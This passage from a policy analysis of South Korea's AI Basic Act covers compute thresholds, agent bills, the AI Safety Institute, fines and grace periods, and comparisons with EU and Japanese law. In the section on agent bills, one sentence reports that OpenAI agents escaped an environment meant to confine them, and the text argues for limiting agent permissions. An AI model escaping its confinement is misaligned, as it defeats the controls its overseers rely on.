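A big advantage of compute as a trigger is that a developer can calculate it before release. The developer knows roughly how many chips it will use and for how long, so it can prepare its risk assessment during training. MSIT can check the figure against logs and chip purchases. Dangerous capability is much harder to measure in advance, and a test can miss an ability that users later discover.

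The main objection to the threshold is that training compute doesn't directly measure what a model can do. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* argues that compute does not reliably predict risk and that the threshold should be removed. Park thinks the threshold needs rethinking because models now gain much of their ability from computing at the time of use. A model may solve a problem in an hour that it can't solve in ten seconds, with no change in its training compute.

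The draft notice addresses part of this criticism by counting the compute used in fine-tuning and other later training, as well as in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of text. But it would not count compute used when the model is running, or account for the tools and software that turn a model into an agent. It could also miss small models trained on a large model's answers, which can gain some of the large model's ability with a fraction of the compute.

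Defenders of compute thresholds reply that the number is only a first filter, meant to pick out a handful of models for closer review and spare thousands of companies from it. The decree follows this logic for huge models, which escape the duties if they pose no wide and serious risk. But a model must meet every criterion to fall under Article 32, so one trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold, stays outside it however dangerous the model proves to be.

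A compute threshold used as a first filter should be broad, or the rules should have another way to cover the models it misses. Korea's threshold of 10^26 operations is narrow, and the decree provides no other way to cover models below it. Setting the threshold high made sense while no Korean company was near it and the ministry had little experience with such models. The case for covering only models above it gets weaker as smaller models improve.

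The Business Software Alliance expects MSIT's study group on amending the Act to review the threshold, and wants the ministry to delay the notice until the group has finished. Waiting would save companies from building procedures twice, but it would also leave the incident deadlines non-binding while AI is advancing very rapidly.

### Bills on high-risk models and agents

Kim Seong-won's bill of 3 August 2026 would also let the state designate models as high-risk, regardless of their training compute. According to 안, the sponsors argue that the current law has only general provisions on high-impact AI and no separate safety regime for high-risk models. This overlooks Article 32, though the sponsors are right that the article does little about dangerous models below the compute threshold. They are mainly concerned about cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

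Designation is also difficult because the state must first discover that a model is dangerous. A compute threshold gives the developer duties from the start. The two would work best together, with compute triggering duties automatically and designation covering the exceptions.

Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party and 11 other lawmakers proposed a bill on AI agents on 25 June. It would require companies to limit an agent's permissions in advance and to manage the security risks and malfunctions that can arise when the agent connects to outside systems. For example, an agent that books travel might be allowed to search for flights and hold a seat, but not to pay. The company can enforce this limit by never giving the agent the card details, which is safer than telling it not to use them.

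Limiting an agent's permissions reduces the damage it can do before anyone reacts. This matters because, in Perez's analysis of AI incidents, when nobody stopped an agent that could in principle have been stopped, it was usually because people lacked the technical means. But OpenAI's agents got out of an environment that was supposed to confine them, so a company would also have to test whether its limits work. An older Korean law, the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, does provide for the "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services.

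Neither bill was close to a vote in early August. Two of the summer's nine amendment bills were open for public comment, and the other seven were with the National Assembly's science and ICT committee.

### The Korea AI Safety Institute

Someone would have to test models to designate them by their danger, and the Korea AI Safety Institute (AISI) is the obvious candidate. Article 12 gives it a legal basis under MSIT. ITIF lists the institute's tasks as analysing AI risks, developing standards and techniques for evaluating safety, and cooperating with other countries. Park records that the ministry also assigned it the Guidelines on Article 32.

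Developers submit their results to the ministry. AISI is not a regulator, and Article 32 does not require developers to give it their models. ITIF wants the National Assembly to authorise AISI to test AI already in use in high-impact sectors, monitor failures and publish its findings. ITIF proposes this as a replacement for the compute threshold, but the tests would be just as useful alongside it, because they could show whether the remedies in a developer's report work.

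In 2025 the institute took part in a joint exercise in which safety institutes from several countries tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity risks. The main aim was to improve testing methods, not to approve or reject particular products.

Much of K-AISI's other work is guidance and forecasting. Its *EU 인공지능법 범용인공지능(GPAI) 실천강령(CoP) 한글 안내서 발간* (2026) announced a Korean guide to the European code of practice for general-purpose models, which could help Korean developers that sell in Europe. The institute also publishes a quarterly forecast. Its *제3차 AI 안전 예측 보고서 발간* (2026) describes the third, in which an analysis of the links between keywords in three months of news coverage found "regulation" at the centre. The analysis shows what journalists were writing about, but gives little information about what any model can do.

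Serious testing of frontier models needs specialists, computing power and access to the models. The government's spending plans do not suggest that it will soon pay for much of this. *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026) reports that MSIT's planned 2027 budget has more than KRW 6 trillion for AI performance and infrastructure and less than KRW 30 billion for safety and trust, a ratio of 224 to 1. The figures came from Lee Ju-hee, a Democratic Party lawmaker who obtained them from the ministry. Some gap is to be expected because data centres and chips cost far more than researchers, but with so little money for safety, MSIT would have to rely largely on what developers report about their own models.

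## How is the Act enforced, and when do fines begin?

When MSIT receives a complaint or suspects a breach of the Act, it normally investigates, orders the company to correct any breach it finds, and fines the company if it disobeys. For two types of breach, it can impose a fine without first issuing an order. The maximum fine is KRW 30 million (about $20,000), and MSIT has said it will not impose any fines until at least 22 January 2027.

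### From complaint to fine

If a customer reports to MSIT that the photo app's realistic beach portraits carry no label, the ministry can investigate the start-up under Article 40 ("Fact-finding investigations" in the Korea Legislation Research Institute's translation). MSIT can also act on its own suspicion. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* lists the duties it may investigate: the labelling of generative AI's output, the safety measures for high-performance AI, and the safeguards for high-impact AI.

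MSIT can require the start-up to hand over relevant data, such as sample files and the app's export settings. It can also send officials to its office to examine business records and operating documents. If they confirm the breach, MSIT can order the start-up to stop or correct it. The start-up pays no fine if it then adds a visible logo to the portraits, but MSIT can fine it if it ignores the order.

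A suspension order can cost a company far more than a fine. MSIT can order a company to suspend a service that threatens safety, according to the law firm Cooley's January 2026 overview of the Act. A service that earns KRW 10 billion a year takes in about KRW 27 million a day, so suspending it for little more than a day would cost as much in lost revenue as the maximum fine.

Lawmakers gave this power little scrutiny. Asia Economy reported in November 2024 that MSIT added Article 40 at a subcommittee meeting on 21 November and that the subcommittee dealt with it in a single day. Companies soon objected that anyone could trigger an investigation by complaining about a missing label. Asia Economy's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act* describes a fear in April 2025 that one investigation could cripple a start-up.

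The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) responded with exceptions in the draft Enforcement Decree, which let it decline to investigate if it already has enough evidence or if someone has complained for an improper purpose. The second exception would help a start-up whose rival files complaints to keep it busy, but not one facing an honest complaint from a customer, however trivial, although MSIT has discretion in that case too.

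### Which breaches carry a direct fine?

According to the Future of Privacy Forum, Article 43 provides for fines in three situations: a company fails to give advance notice that its service uses generative or high-impact AI, fails to appoint a required domestic representative, or disobeys an order from MSIT. IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* also gives the number as three.

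Cooley adds refusing a government inspection to the list. The shorter list is probably correct, because two analyses agree on it and Cooley puts inspections in the same entry as corrective orders. A company would still be unwise to refuse an inspection, since that could prompt a corrective order.

| Duty | Direct fine | Corrective order, with a fine for disobeying it |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice of generative or high-impact AI (Article 31) | Yes | Not needed before a fine |
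| Label on generative AI's output (Article 31) | No | Yes |
| Deepfake notice (Article 31) | No | Yes |
| Safety of high-performance AI (Article 32) | No | Yes |
| Review of high-impact status (Article 33) | No | Not among the duties MSIT may investigate |
| Safeguards for high-impact AI (Article 34) | No | Yes |
| Effort to assess impact on rights (Article 35) | No | Not among the duties MSIT may investigate |
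| Domestic representative (Article 36) | Yes | Not needed before a fine |

The two breaches that carry a direct fine are easy to prove: failing to tell people that an app uses AI and, for a foreign company, failing to give MSIT the name of a representative. Whether a company's risk management is good enough is a matter of judgment, so it makes sense for MSIT to tell the company what is wrong before punishing it.

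The drawback is that a company can wait to comply until it is ordered to. If a recruitment site has no human oversight, MSIT must find out, investigate and issue an order before it can fine the site. A site that then complies promptly pays no fine for the earlier months, even if it ranked thousands of applicants unfairly.

A company faces no separate penalty for skipping the review of whether its AI system is high-impact. But if the system turns out to be high-impact, the company has probably also skipped the safeguards in Article 34, and MSIT can issue an order about those.

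### The grace period

The grace period began when the Act took effect and lasts at least a year. When the ministry announced the grace period on 12 November 2025, it was still collecting opinions on the exact length and how to run it.

The grace period has no evident basis in the Act. In July 2025 Bae Kyung-hoon, then the nominee for science minister, told the National Assembly that he supported amending the law to suspend the provision on fines (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea science minister nominee backs delaying AI law's fine provision*). Such an amendment would have given companies a legal guarantee. MSIT instead announced the grace period alongside the draft decree, without listing it among the decree's provisions. The grace period is a promise about how the ministry will use its powers, and the ministry can extend or end it without a vote in the Assembly.

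The promise covers investigations as well as fines. Asia Economy's *Vice Prime Minister Bae Kyunghoon* reports that Bae, by then the minister, told lawmakers on 29 October 2025 that the government was considering this to ease the pressure on start-ups. The lawmaker Hwang Jeong-a wanted start-ups and other young technology companies to have three years without investigations or fines. MSIT settled on at least one year for everyone.

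The day before the Act took effect, MSIT said it would investigate only in exceptional cases, when there are deaths, human rights violations or damage to the nation, according to Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content*. "Human rights violations" could be a broad category. A hiring system that marks women down arguably violates their right to equality, although MSIT evidently has rarer and more serious cases in mind.

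These exceptions concern investigations, and MSIT does not appear to have said that it would also fine a company in such a case. It could still issue a corrective order, because Article 40 remains in force during the grace period. It can also continue to confirm whether systems are high-impact, advise companies and revise its Guidelines.

The government has suspended the sanctions but not the duties, as 이근우 puts it in the column under 정's byline. A customer who sues over a breach in 2026 can therefore rely on duties that already applied, and a judge has no reason to treat MSIT's promise as a defence.

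Fines can begin on 22 January 2027 at the earliest. As of early December 2026, MSIT does not appear to have announced an extension, and it has not confirmed that fines will start on that day. A company whose chatbot still gives no notice on 22 January would be in breach that day, whatever MSIT decides about the months before.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 November 2024 | Subcommittee adds the investigation power |
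| 26 December 2024 | National Assembly passes the Act |
| 21 January 2025 | Government promulgates it |
| 14 July 2025 | Ministerial nominee backs suspending fines by amendment |
| 12 November 2025 | MSIT announces a grace period of at least one year |
| 22 January 2026 | Act and decree take effect; grace period begins |
| 21 July 2026 | Further amendments come fully into force |
| 6 November 2026 | Presidential council adopts a framework for AI legislation |
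| December 2026 | MSIT plans a public hearing on amending the Act |
| 21 January 2027 | Minimum grace period ends |
| 22 January 2027 | Earliest date for fines |

### Is KRW 30 million a deterrent?

For a large company, hardly. A company with a turnover of KRW 1 trillion, one of the thresholds for appointing a representative, would lose 0.003 per cent of it:

30,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000,000 = 0.00003 = 0.003%

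For a start-up with a turnover of KRW 300 million, the same fine would be 10 per cent of its turnover. A flat maximum is therefore proportionally largest for the companies the government most wants to spare, though MSIT can fine them less. European fines, by contrast, can reach 7 per cent of worldwide turnover.

The deterrent is weaker still because a company may not be caught. If it thinks it has a one in ten chance of a fine for leaving out the advance notice, the expected cost is at most KRW 3 million. A notice costs very little, so even a small fine may be enough to make companies give one. The safeguards for high-impact AI cost far more, and a company can wait for an order before putting them in place.

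Companies have larger sums at stake outside the Act, including damages. A person harmed by an AI system can sue under the general law, and a company that ignored its duties under the Act would find it harder to argue that it took reasonable care. The claimant would still have to prove the harm and show that the system caused it, which is difficult, for example, for a job applicant who never saw the score the system gave them.

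On 27 November 2026, EDaily reported a proposal for class actions, which could matter more than a higher fine because individual claims are often too small to be worth a lawyer's fee. If a faulty ranking wrongly rejected 10,000 applicants, few would sue alone for KRW 300,000. But if a court awarded that amount to each of them in a class action, the company would owe KRW 3 billion, a hundred times the maximum fine.

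Data protection law already poses a serious risk to companies. In August 2025 the Personal Information Protection Commission, a separate regulator, fined SK Telecom about KRW 134.8 billion over a leak of customers' data, roughly 4,500 times the maximum fine under the AI Basic Act. The commission can also interrupt a service. In February 2025 it announced a suspension of new downloads of the Chinese chatbot app DeepSeek over possible breaches of data protection law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The commission would not act over a missing AI label, but it could if a company trained a hiring model on unlawfully collected CVs.

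A company can also lose public contracts. State bodies already favour high-impact AI whose provider has assessed its effect on people's rights. The July amendments added a scheme for confirming AI products and services for public procurement. 이 distinguishes this scheme from MSIT's confirmation of high-impact status. A ministry choosing between two hiring systems would have good reason to avoid one whose provider was under a corrective order. Losing a KRW 500 million contract would cost that provider revenue worth nearly 17 times the maximum fine.

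These risks make the low fine less important for companies that handle personal data or sell to the state. They give companies much less reason to follow the labelling duties, because someone who mistakes an unlabelled picture for a photograph usually suffers no loss that a court would compensate, and the picture may involve no personal data.

### The first year

MSIT has spent the first year mostly answering questions. 조 counts 461 online enquiries up to late September, mostly about transparency (212) and high-impact status (117). That is a little under two a day, which is modest for a law that covers every industry. The figures show where companies are confused, but they don't measure how many comply.

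MSIT does not appear to have announced any investigation or corrective order under the Act. Its policy is to investigate only grave cases, so the lack of announcements does not show how well companies are complying. Nobody outside the ministry can tell, because it has published no check of how many services carry the required notices and labels.

심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*, reports Amazon Web Services' view that a first year focused on guidance instead of punishment could serve as a reference for other countries. The company sells computing and AI models to Korean companies, so it has an obvious interest in light enforcement. Still, starting with guidance was sensible because the final rules came so late. Lee judges the government's preparations in 2025 insufficient, despite some progress.

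The argument for guidance instead of fines gets weaker with time. By January 2027, companies will have had the transparency Guidelines for a year, and it will be hard to excuse a chatbot that doesn't give users the required notice. There is more reason to wait on high-performance AI and high-impact AI, because MSIT had still not adopted its detailed notices for them by late October. It would be reasonable to start by fining companies that fail to notify users, and wait longer to fine other violations.

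### Too blunt, or too weak?

The think tank ITIF objects to what it calls the Act's "blunt regulatory mandates", mainly labels, compute thresholds and paperwork. It wants each ministry to set measurable outcomes for AI in its own field, and the national standards institute to design tests of whether systems achieve them. For example, tests would have to show that a hiring system does not reject qualified women more often than equally qualified men.

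An applicant would learn more from such a test than from a published risk policy. But someone has to choose the measure, and people disagree about what counts as fair or qualified. Ministries would need years to choose measures for ten fields. In the meantime, the records that Article 34 requires are among the few things an investigator could use to work out why a system went wrong. The two approaches could also coexist, with tests replacing paperwork in each field as they become available.

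ITIF made narrower requests about enforcement in 2025, before the Act took effect. It asked for a grace period, which MSIT granted. It also wanted sanctions to rise for repeated or systemic breaches and stay proportionate for minor ones. It asked that inspectors be allowed to request only the information they need to check compliance, with strong protection for trade secrets. Park reports that the Business Software Alliance also asked MSIT to clarify how its investigation powers would work. These requests are easier to accept than the wholesale redesign. Companies have less reason to fear inspectors when they know what inspectors may ask for, and higher fines for repeat offenders would strengthen the weak deterrent for large companies.

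Industry's wider complaint is uncertainty, and the Federation of Korean Industries has made 19 proposals based on it. MSIT's leniency only partly addresses that complaint, because a start-up can rely on it this year but can't show an investor a legal rule requiring it to continue.

Civil-society groups make the opposite criticism. Four have led the campaign since 2023: the lawyers' association Minbyun, the Institute for Digital Rights, the Digital Justice Network and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy. They want rules closer to Europe's, including bans on certain uses of AI, which the Korean Act lacks. On 23 January 2026, the day after the Act took effect, they said in a statement that it ignores citizens' safety and human rights.

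The National Human Rights Commission has taken a similar position. In September 2025 it objected to postponing the Act's regulatory provisions, and in December it recommended changes to the draft decree to protect human dignity and other rights. MSIT kept the start date, but a year without fines and with hardly any investigations comes close to the postponement the commission had opposed.

The government answers that it follows a principle of "minimum necessary regulation", a phrase Park quotes from an MSIT press release. Officials can fairly point out that other laws already protect people against discrimination, leaks of personal data and unsafe products. That argument works best where another regulator is active, as in data protection, but it works poorly for a job applicant who does not know that AI was involved.

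Park shares the critics' concern about affected persons but not their preference for a European model. Park thinks rules that apply to every industry tend to duplicate existing ones and regulate too much. These views are compatible because a law can cover fewer systems and still protect the people those systems affect.

### Redress for affected persons

Anyone can report a breach to MSIT, including a job applicant to whom the company owes no explanation. MSIT can then order the company to improve its system, which would help later applicants. The applicant who complained gets neither the job nor compensation, and any fine goes to the state.

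Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly Research Service, told the November seminar in Seoul that the Act does not adequately address compensation or how developers and operators should share liability. 김 reports that Jeong wants lawmakers to work out how AI harm should fit with existing damages rules and insurance.

Jeong thinks the problem is growing because AI agents act instead of only advising. Suppose an agent that manages a shop's stock misreads a sales report, orders 5,000 umbrellas instead of 50, and pays the supplier within seconds. The fault could lie in the model, in the instructions of the company that built the agent, or in the shop's data, and nobody can tell which without a record of each step. Jeong therefore wants companies to keep logs that let an investigator reconstruct an accident, and wants lawmakers to decide who pays when a model that worked properly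 when delivered develops a fault after further training or an update.

Human approval can prevent some of these losses if it comes before the payment, but requiring it at every step defeats the purpose of using an agent. Jeong would have companies separate the actions that need prior approval from those the agent may take alone. In the shop, the agent might reorder up to 100 items on its own and ask before buying more.

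Yet Jeong also warns against adding rules merely because someone expects a problem, and wants the government to assess a regulation's social and economic effects before legislating. This caution applies more to new duties than to compensation rules, because a duty to file reports costs every company something, while a compensation rule costs a careful company little beyond insurance if no harm occurs.

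None of the summer's amendment bills that 안 describes would create a right to compensation. One would add children and teenagers to the "AI-vulnerable" groups that the state must make policies to protect. Another, from Chae Hyun-il of the Democratic Party, would require public bodies to review an AI system's security before using it and to control its access to their data. Both bills aim to prevent harm and would not help people who have already suffered it.

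### The legislative framework of November 2026

Any change to fines or redress will now have to fit the government-wide framework for AI legislation that the Presidential Council on National AI Strategy adopted on 6 November 2026. 박 (2026) reports in *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다…AI전략위, 7개 TF 신설* that ministries should first consider amending the AI Basic Act or another existing law, and propose a new law only if an amendment would not be enough.

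The council was reacting to a sharp rise in the number of AI bills. Lawmakers and the government have introduced 477 bills that mention AI in the roughly 29 months since the current National Assembly opened, or about 16 a month. The previous Assembly received 170 in four years, fewer than four a month. Many of the new bills deal with a single industry, so a company that sells one product to hospitals, schools and factories could face three overlapping sets of duties.

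The framework sets four directions:

- build AI legislation around the AI Basic Act;
- fill the gaps in defence and national security;
- make the rules more predictable for companies;
- respond immediately when AI causes harm.

The AI Basic Act exempts AI used only for defence or security, so those areas may get separate laws. 조 reports that Ha Jung-woo, the council's vice-chair, told the meeting that the aim was to make the rules predictable for companies and to reassure the public.

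Under this approach, a duty on social networks to preserve AI labels would probably go into the existing law on information networks. Rules on compensation could go into the AI Basic Act or the general law on damages. The advantage of using the general law is that courts already apply it to every kind of defendant, including companies that MSIT regards as mere users of AI. For example, an employer that rejects an applicant based on a score bought from another company owes no duties under the AI Basic Act, but it can still be sued.

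The last direction partly conflicts with Jeong's advice to assess a regulation's effects before passing it, because the government can rarely respond quickly and also study the matter first.

The framework guides ministries, but most bills do not formally come from them. Park cites an OECD figure that the executive initiates only 6 per cent of Korea's primary laws. The government has more influence than this figure suggests, because ministries often have lawmakers introduce bills for them. This also lets ministries avoid the regulatory impact assessment that their own bills would need. If the framework left this route open, it could bring order to the AI bills but still leave many of them without the prior assessment that Jeong recommends.

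## How does the Act compare with the rules of the European Union and Japan?

The European Union backs its AI rules with heavy fines, while Japan's AI law has no fines. Korea's Act combines binding duties with small fines. The table compares the three laws as of early December 2026.

| | Korea | European Union | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | None | Listed practices such as social scoring and, since 2 December 2026, AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent | None |
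| Sensitive uses | High-impact AI in ten fields | High-risk AI, either in listed uses or in products with their own safety rules | No special category |
| Labelling | Advance notice, output label, deepfake notice | Notice for chatbots, machine-readable marks, deepfake disclosure | Voluntary |
| Most capable models | At least 10^26 operations, plus two other criteria | Extra duties for models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations | No special duties |
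| Who bears the duties | Developers and AI-using operators | Mainly providers and deployers | Every business that develops or uses AI, but only to cooperate with the government |
| Checks before sale | Review of high-impact status | Conformity assessment of high-risk AI, from December 2027 | None |
| Maximum penalty | KRW 30 million (about $20,000) | €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover | None |
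| Dates | In force since 22 January 2026; no fines before 22 January 2027 | In stages from February 2025 to August 2028 | In force since June 2025, fully since September 2025 |

### Where European law goes further

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI. Companies may not score people's general social behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment, build face-recognition databases by scraping photos from the internet, or, except for medical or safety reasons, infer people's emotions at work or school. A camera that guesses from pupils' faces whether they are bored is therefore illegal in an EU classroom. Korea's Act does not ban such a camera and would class it as high-impact only if the school used it to assess the pupils.

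European law also requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes on sale. The provider must show that the system meets requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security, and then sign a declaration. For most stand-alone systems, including hiring tools, the provider carries out the assessment itself. Outside assessors mainly assess biometric systems and products such as medical devices. The European self-assessment resembles the Korean review of high-impact status but is more demanding, because the company must establish that the system is fit for sale.

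The two laws also divide responsibility differently. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) defines a provider as an organisation that develops AI and distributes it under its own brand, and a deployer as one that uses AI in its operations. A company that screens applicants with software it bought is a deployer. It will have to follow the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight and tell applicants that it is using the system. MSIT regards the same company as a user with no duties.

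The deployer's role also affects what audiences are told. A Korean film studio that uses AI to make an actor look younger does not have to tell anyone. A European studio must disclose a deepfake to its viewers, although a brief mention is enough for an obviously artistic work. The European definition of a deepfake is narrower, covering content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events. A photorealistic image of a street that does not exist may therefore need a visible label in Korea but no deepfake disclosure in Europe.

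Korea has no clear rule on what the original developer must do once another company has turned its system into a high-risk one. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act this summer, sets out detailed duties. The original provider is no longer the provider of the changed system, but it must give the new provider enough documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limits and failures, and allow technical access for testing. These duties don't apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. That exception is generous, since a cautious provider could include this restriction in every contract.

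The European list of sensitive uses is also more specific about employment. It names promotion, dismissal, performance monitoring and task allocation based on a worker's behaviour. The Korean bill on workplace AI would add most of these. The European list also includes the pricing of life and health insurance, which the Korean list may not cover, and exams at every level of education, whereas the Korean entry goes only as far as secondary school.

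### General-purpose models and the code of practice

The EU regulates general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other companies can build into their products. Every provider must document its model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties unless the models present systemic risk.

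If training a model took more than 10^25 operations, the EU law presumes that the model presents systemic risk. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The provider can try to rebut the presumption. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as those above it.

Korea's threshold is ten times Europe's, so the developer of a model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations would have the extra duties in Europe but none under Article 32 in Korea. SK Telecom's A.X K1 is below both thresholds, but if the company offered it in Europe, it would still have at least some of the basic duties that apply to all general-purpose models.

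Providers can use a code of practice to show that they meet these duties. Under its transparency chapter, signatories commit to keeping the model's documentation for ten years and answering requests within 14 days from companies that build on the model, as Kyrychenko and colleagues describe. Under the copyright chapter, signatories' web crawlers must respect the restrictions that websites set.

The chapter on safety and security applies to models with systemic risk. The developer must decide in advance which risks it will accept, test the model against those criteria and give independent evaluators access. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must withhold or restrict the model, improve its safeguards and assess it again. The developer must finish its safety framework at least two weeks before release and give it to the EU's AI Office within five business days of confirming it. A Korean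 developer, by contrast, can file its first results after release.

Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that refuses has the same binding duties and must show in some other way that it meets them. A company that signs can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, but the AI Office can still find that it has broken the law. According to the European Union, codes of practice do not create a presumption of conformity, which would require a regulator to treat a company as compliant unless there is evidence to the contrary.

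MSIT's Guidelines in Korea also describe one way to meet a binding duty. But no company signs them, so nobody outside the ministry can see which developers have committed to following them.

### The delayed European timetable

Most EU duties for high-risk AI were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Technical standards and national authorities were not ready, so the EU postponed the duties through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which became Regulation 2026/1744. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records the vote on 16 June. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

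| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; powers to investigate and fine providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marks on output from systems already on the market before 2 August; bans on AI for non-consensual sexual images and child abuse material |
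| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk AI, such as hiring tools |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The four extra months for marking applied only to existing generative systems. A chatbot already on the market still had to identify itself as AI from 2 August, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator.

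Korea's high-impact duties took effect more than 22 months before the European duties for stand-alone systems. Both governments had fallen behind with the detailed rules, but Korea kept its starting date and suspended fines, while Europe postponed the date. Korea's approach gives companies a reason to start work sooner, though Europe's gives them more legal certainty because the delay is written into the law.

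European penalties will be much heavier for large companies. Most breaches, including breaches of the high-risk duties, carry a maximum fine of €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of KRW 1 trillion, 3 per cent is KRW 30 billion, a thousand times the Korean maximum.

For a very small company, the maximum fine is higher in Korea than in Europe, because Europe applies the lower of the two limits to small and medium-sized firms. A start-up with a turnover of KRW 300 million that fails to tell users they are talking to AI could be fined at most KRW 9 million in Europe, compared with KRW 30 million in Korea.

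The European Union also exempts high-risk systems that are on the market before the new dates, as long as their design does not change significantly. A company that lawfully sells one unit in time can keep selling others of the same type and model. This spares companies from having to rebuild old products, but it rewards those that launch just before the deadline. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030.

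In 이 and 남 (2026), *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수"*, the law firm Hwawoo advises Korean companies that sell in Europe to use the extra time before Europe's postponed deadline to classify and document their systems, because the requirements remain in place. Park Jung-ho, an executive at the Korean company NewN AI, expects higher compliance costs for firms that expand abroad, but thinks the rules could make Korean AI more trustworthy and competitive.

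### Japan's law without penalties

Japan passed its law to promote the development and use of AI, known as the AI Promotion Act, in 2025. It has 28 main articles, and only Article 7 is specifically about the responsibilities of businesses. Under it, businesses should try to use AI to become more efficient and create new industries, and they "must cooperate" with the measures of national and local governments.

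Article 7 of the Japanese Act covers any business that develops or provides AI products or uses AI in its own work. It is therefore broader than the Korean Act, which, as MSIT reads it, does not cover an employer that screens applicants with bought software. But the Japanese Act's only binding duty on such an employer is to cooperate.

Under Article 16, the government collects information on AI, analyses cases in which wrongful or inappropriate use has infringed people's rights, and considers how to respond. It can then give companies guidance and advice. The article does not let officials search a company's premises, order it to change a product or fine it. A company that ignored its duty to cooperate would face no penalty under the Act.

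Publicity may put some pressure on companies. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, a legal guide, says the government may disclose relevant information publicly. The official summary, the Government of Japan's *Outline of the Act on Promotion*, also mentions "announcement" alongside guidance and advice. The text of the Japanese Act is vaguer, referring to providing information and taking "other necessary measures" without expressly mentioning naming companies. Public criticism would worry a firm that sells to Japanese banks or ministries much more than the maker of an overseas app with few customers to lose.

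This flexibility lets the government examine a new kind of harm without first deciding whether the AI belongs to a listed category or exceeds a compute threshold. But a company can refuse the advice that follows.

Much of the practical detail of Japan's AI law is in plans and guidelines. The law puts AI policy under a headquarters led by the prime minister, with every cabinet minister as a member. It also requires an AI Basic Plan, which the cabinet first adopted on 23 December 2025. The Japanese firm TIMEWELL reports that the plan includes more than ¥1 trillion of investment in AI, generative AI for 100,000 public servants, and an expansion of Japan's AI Safety Institute towards 200 staff.

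Article 13 of Japan's AI law requires the government to issue guidelines on the appropriate development and use of AI. The guidelines from Japan's Cabinet Office (2026) address public bodies and ordinary citizens as well as companies, and encourage citizens to use AI responsibly and learn how it works. Two ministries publish separate guidelines with more specific advice for companies. Version 1.2, of 31 March 2026, has 42 pages of main text and 185 pages of annexes, and is the first version to explicitly cover AI agents and "physical AI", such as robots.

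*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compares eight jurisdictions, including Korea, Japan and the EU. It scores legal force separately from clarity, because voluntary guidance can be more detailed than a law and still carry no penalty. For example, more than 200 pages of advice can tell a company more about good practice than a short binding article does.

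### One applicant-ranking system in three cities

Suppose company B opens its recruitment site in Seoul, Paris and Tokyo in December 2026. It uses company A's model to rank applicants for each job, and employers mostly follow the ranking.

In Seoul, the system is high-impact, so the duties in Article 34 already apply to A and B but not to the employers. If B has no human oversight of the system, it is already breaking the Act, even though MSIT is not yet imposing fines.

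Hiring is also on the list of sensitive uses in Paris. Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) lists CV analysis as an example of high-risk AI. But the duties for such systems do not apply until 2 December 2027, so B can open the site without a conformity assessment. If B never significantly changes the design, it may not need one later either. However, a hiring model needs retraining as jobs and applicants change, and this could eventually amount to a significant change.

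Careful human review generally takes a system out of Korea's high-impact category, but B could not avoid the European category by having recruiters read every application. European law exempts some listed systems that pose little risk, such as those that do a narrow preparatory task, but not systems that profile people. Scoring applicants on their experience and abilities counts as profiling.

Some parts of the European AI Act already apply to the site. B may not add a feature that judges from a video interview whether an applicant is nervous, because the ban on inferring emotions at work very probably covers recruitment. To test whether its model disadvantages disabled applicants, A needs to know who is disabled, which European data protection law treats as especially sensitive information. A new European Union rule lets companies such as A process this data to detect and correct bias if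 no other data will do, provided they protect it strictly and delete it afterwards.

The applicant in Paris can also rely on data protection law, which restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can itself be such a decision if another company relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, B's ranking could count as an automated decision even though an employer makes the final choice. If so, a rejected applicant would already have a claim against B, a year before the high-risk duties begin.

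In Tokyo, A, B and the employers must all cooperate with government measures. If many women complain that the site ranks them too low, the government can study the complaints and advise B to correct the model. B should take the business guidelines seriously, but ignoring them does not break the AI Promotion Act. An applicant who wanted compensation would have to use other laws.

So the site without human oversight breaks AI law only in Seoul. The applicant probably has the best legal claim in Paris, though under a law that is not specifically about AI. From December 2027, Paris will also have the strictest AI rules, at least for new systems, and employers there will have their own duties.

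### Sexualised images and the limits of a label

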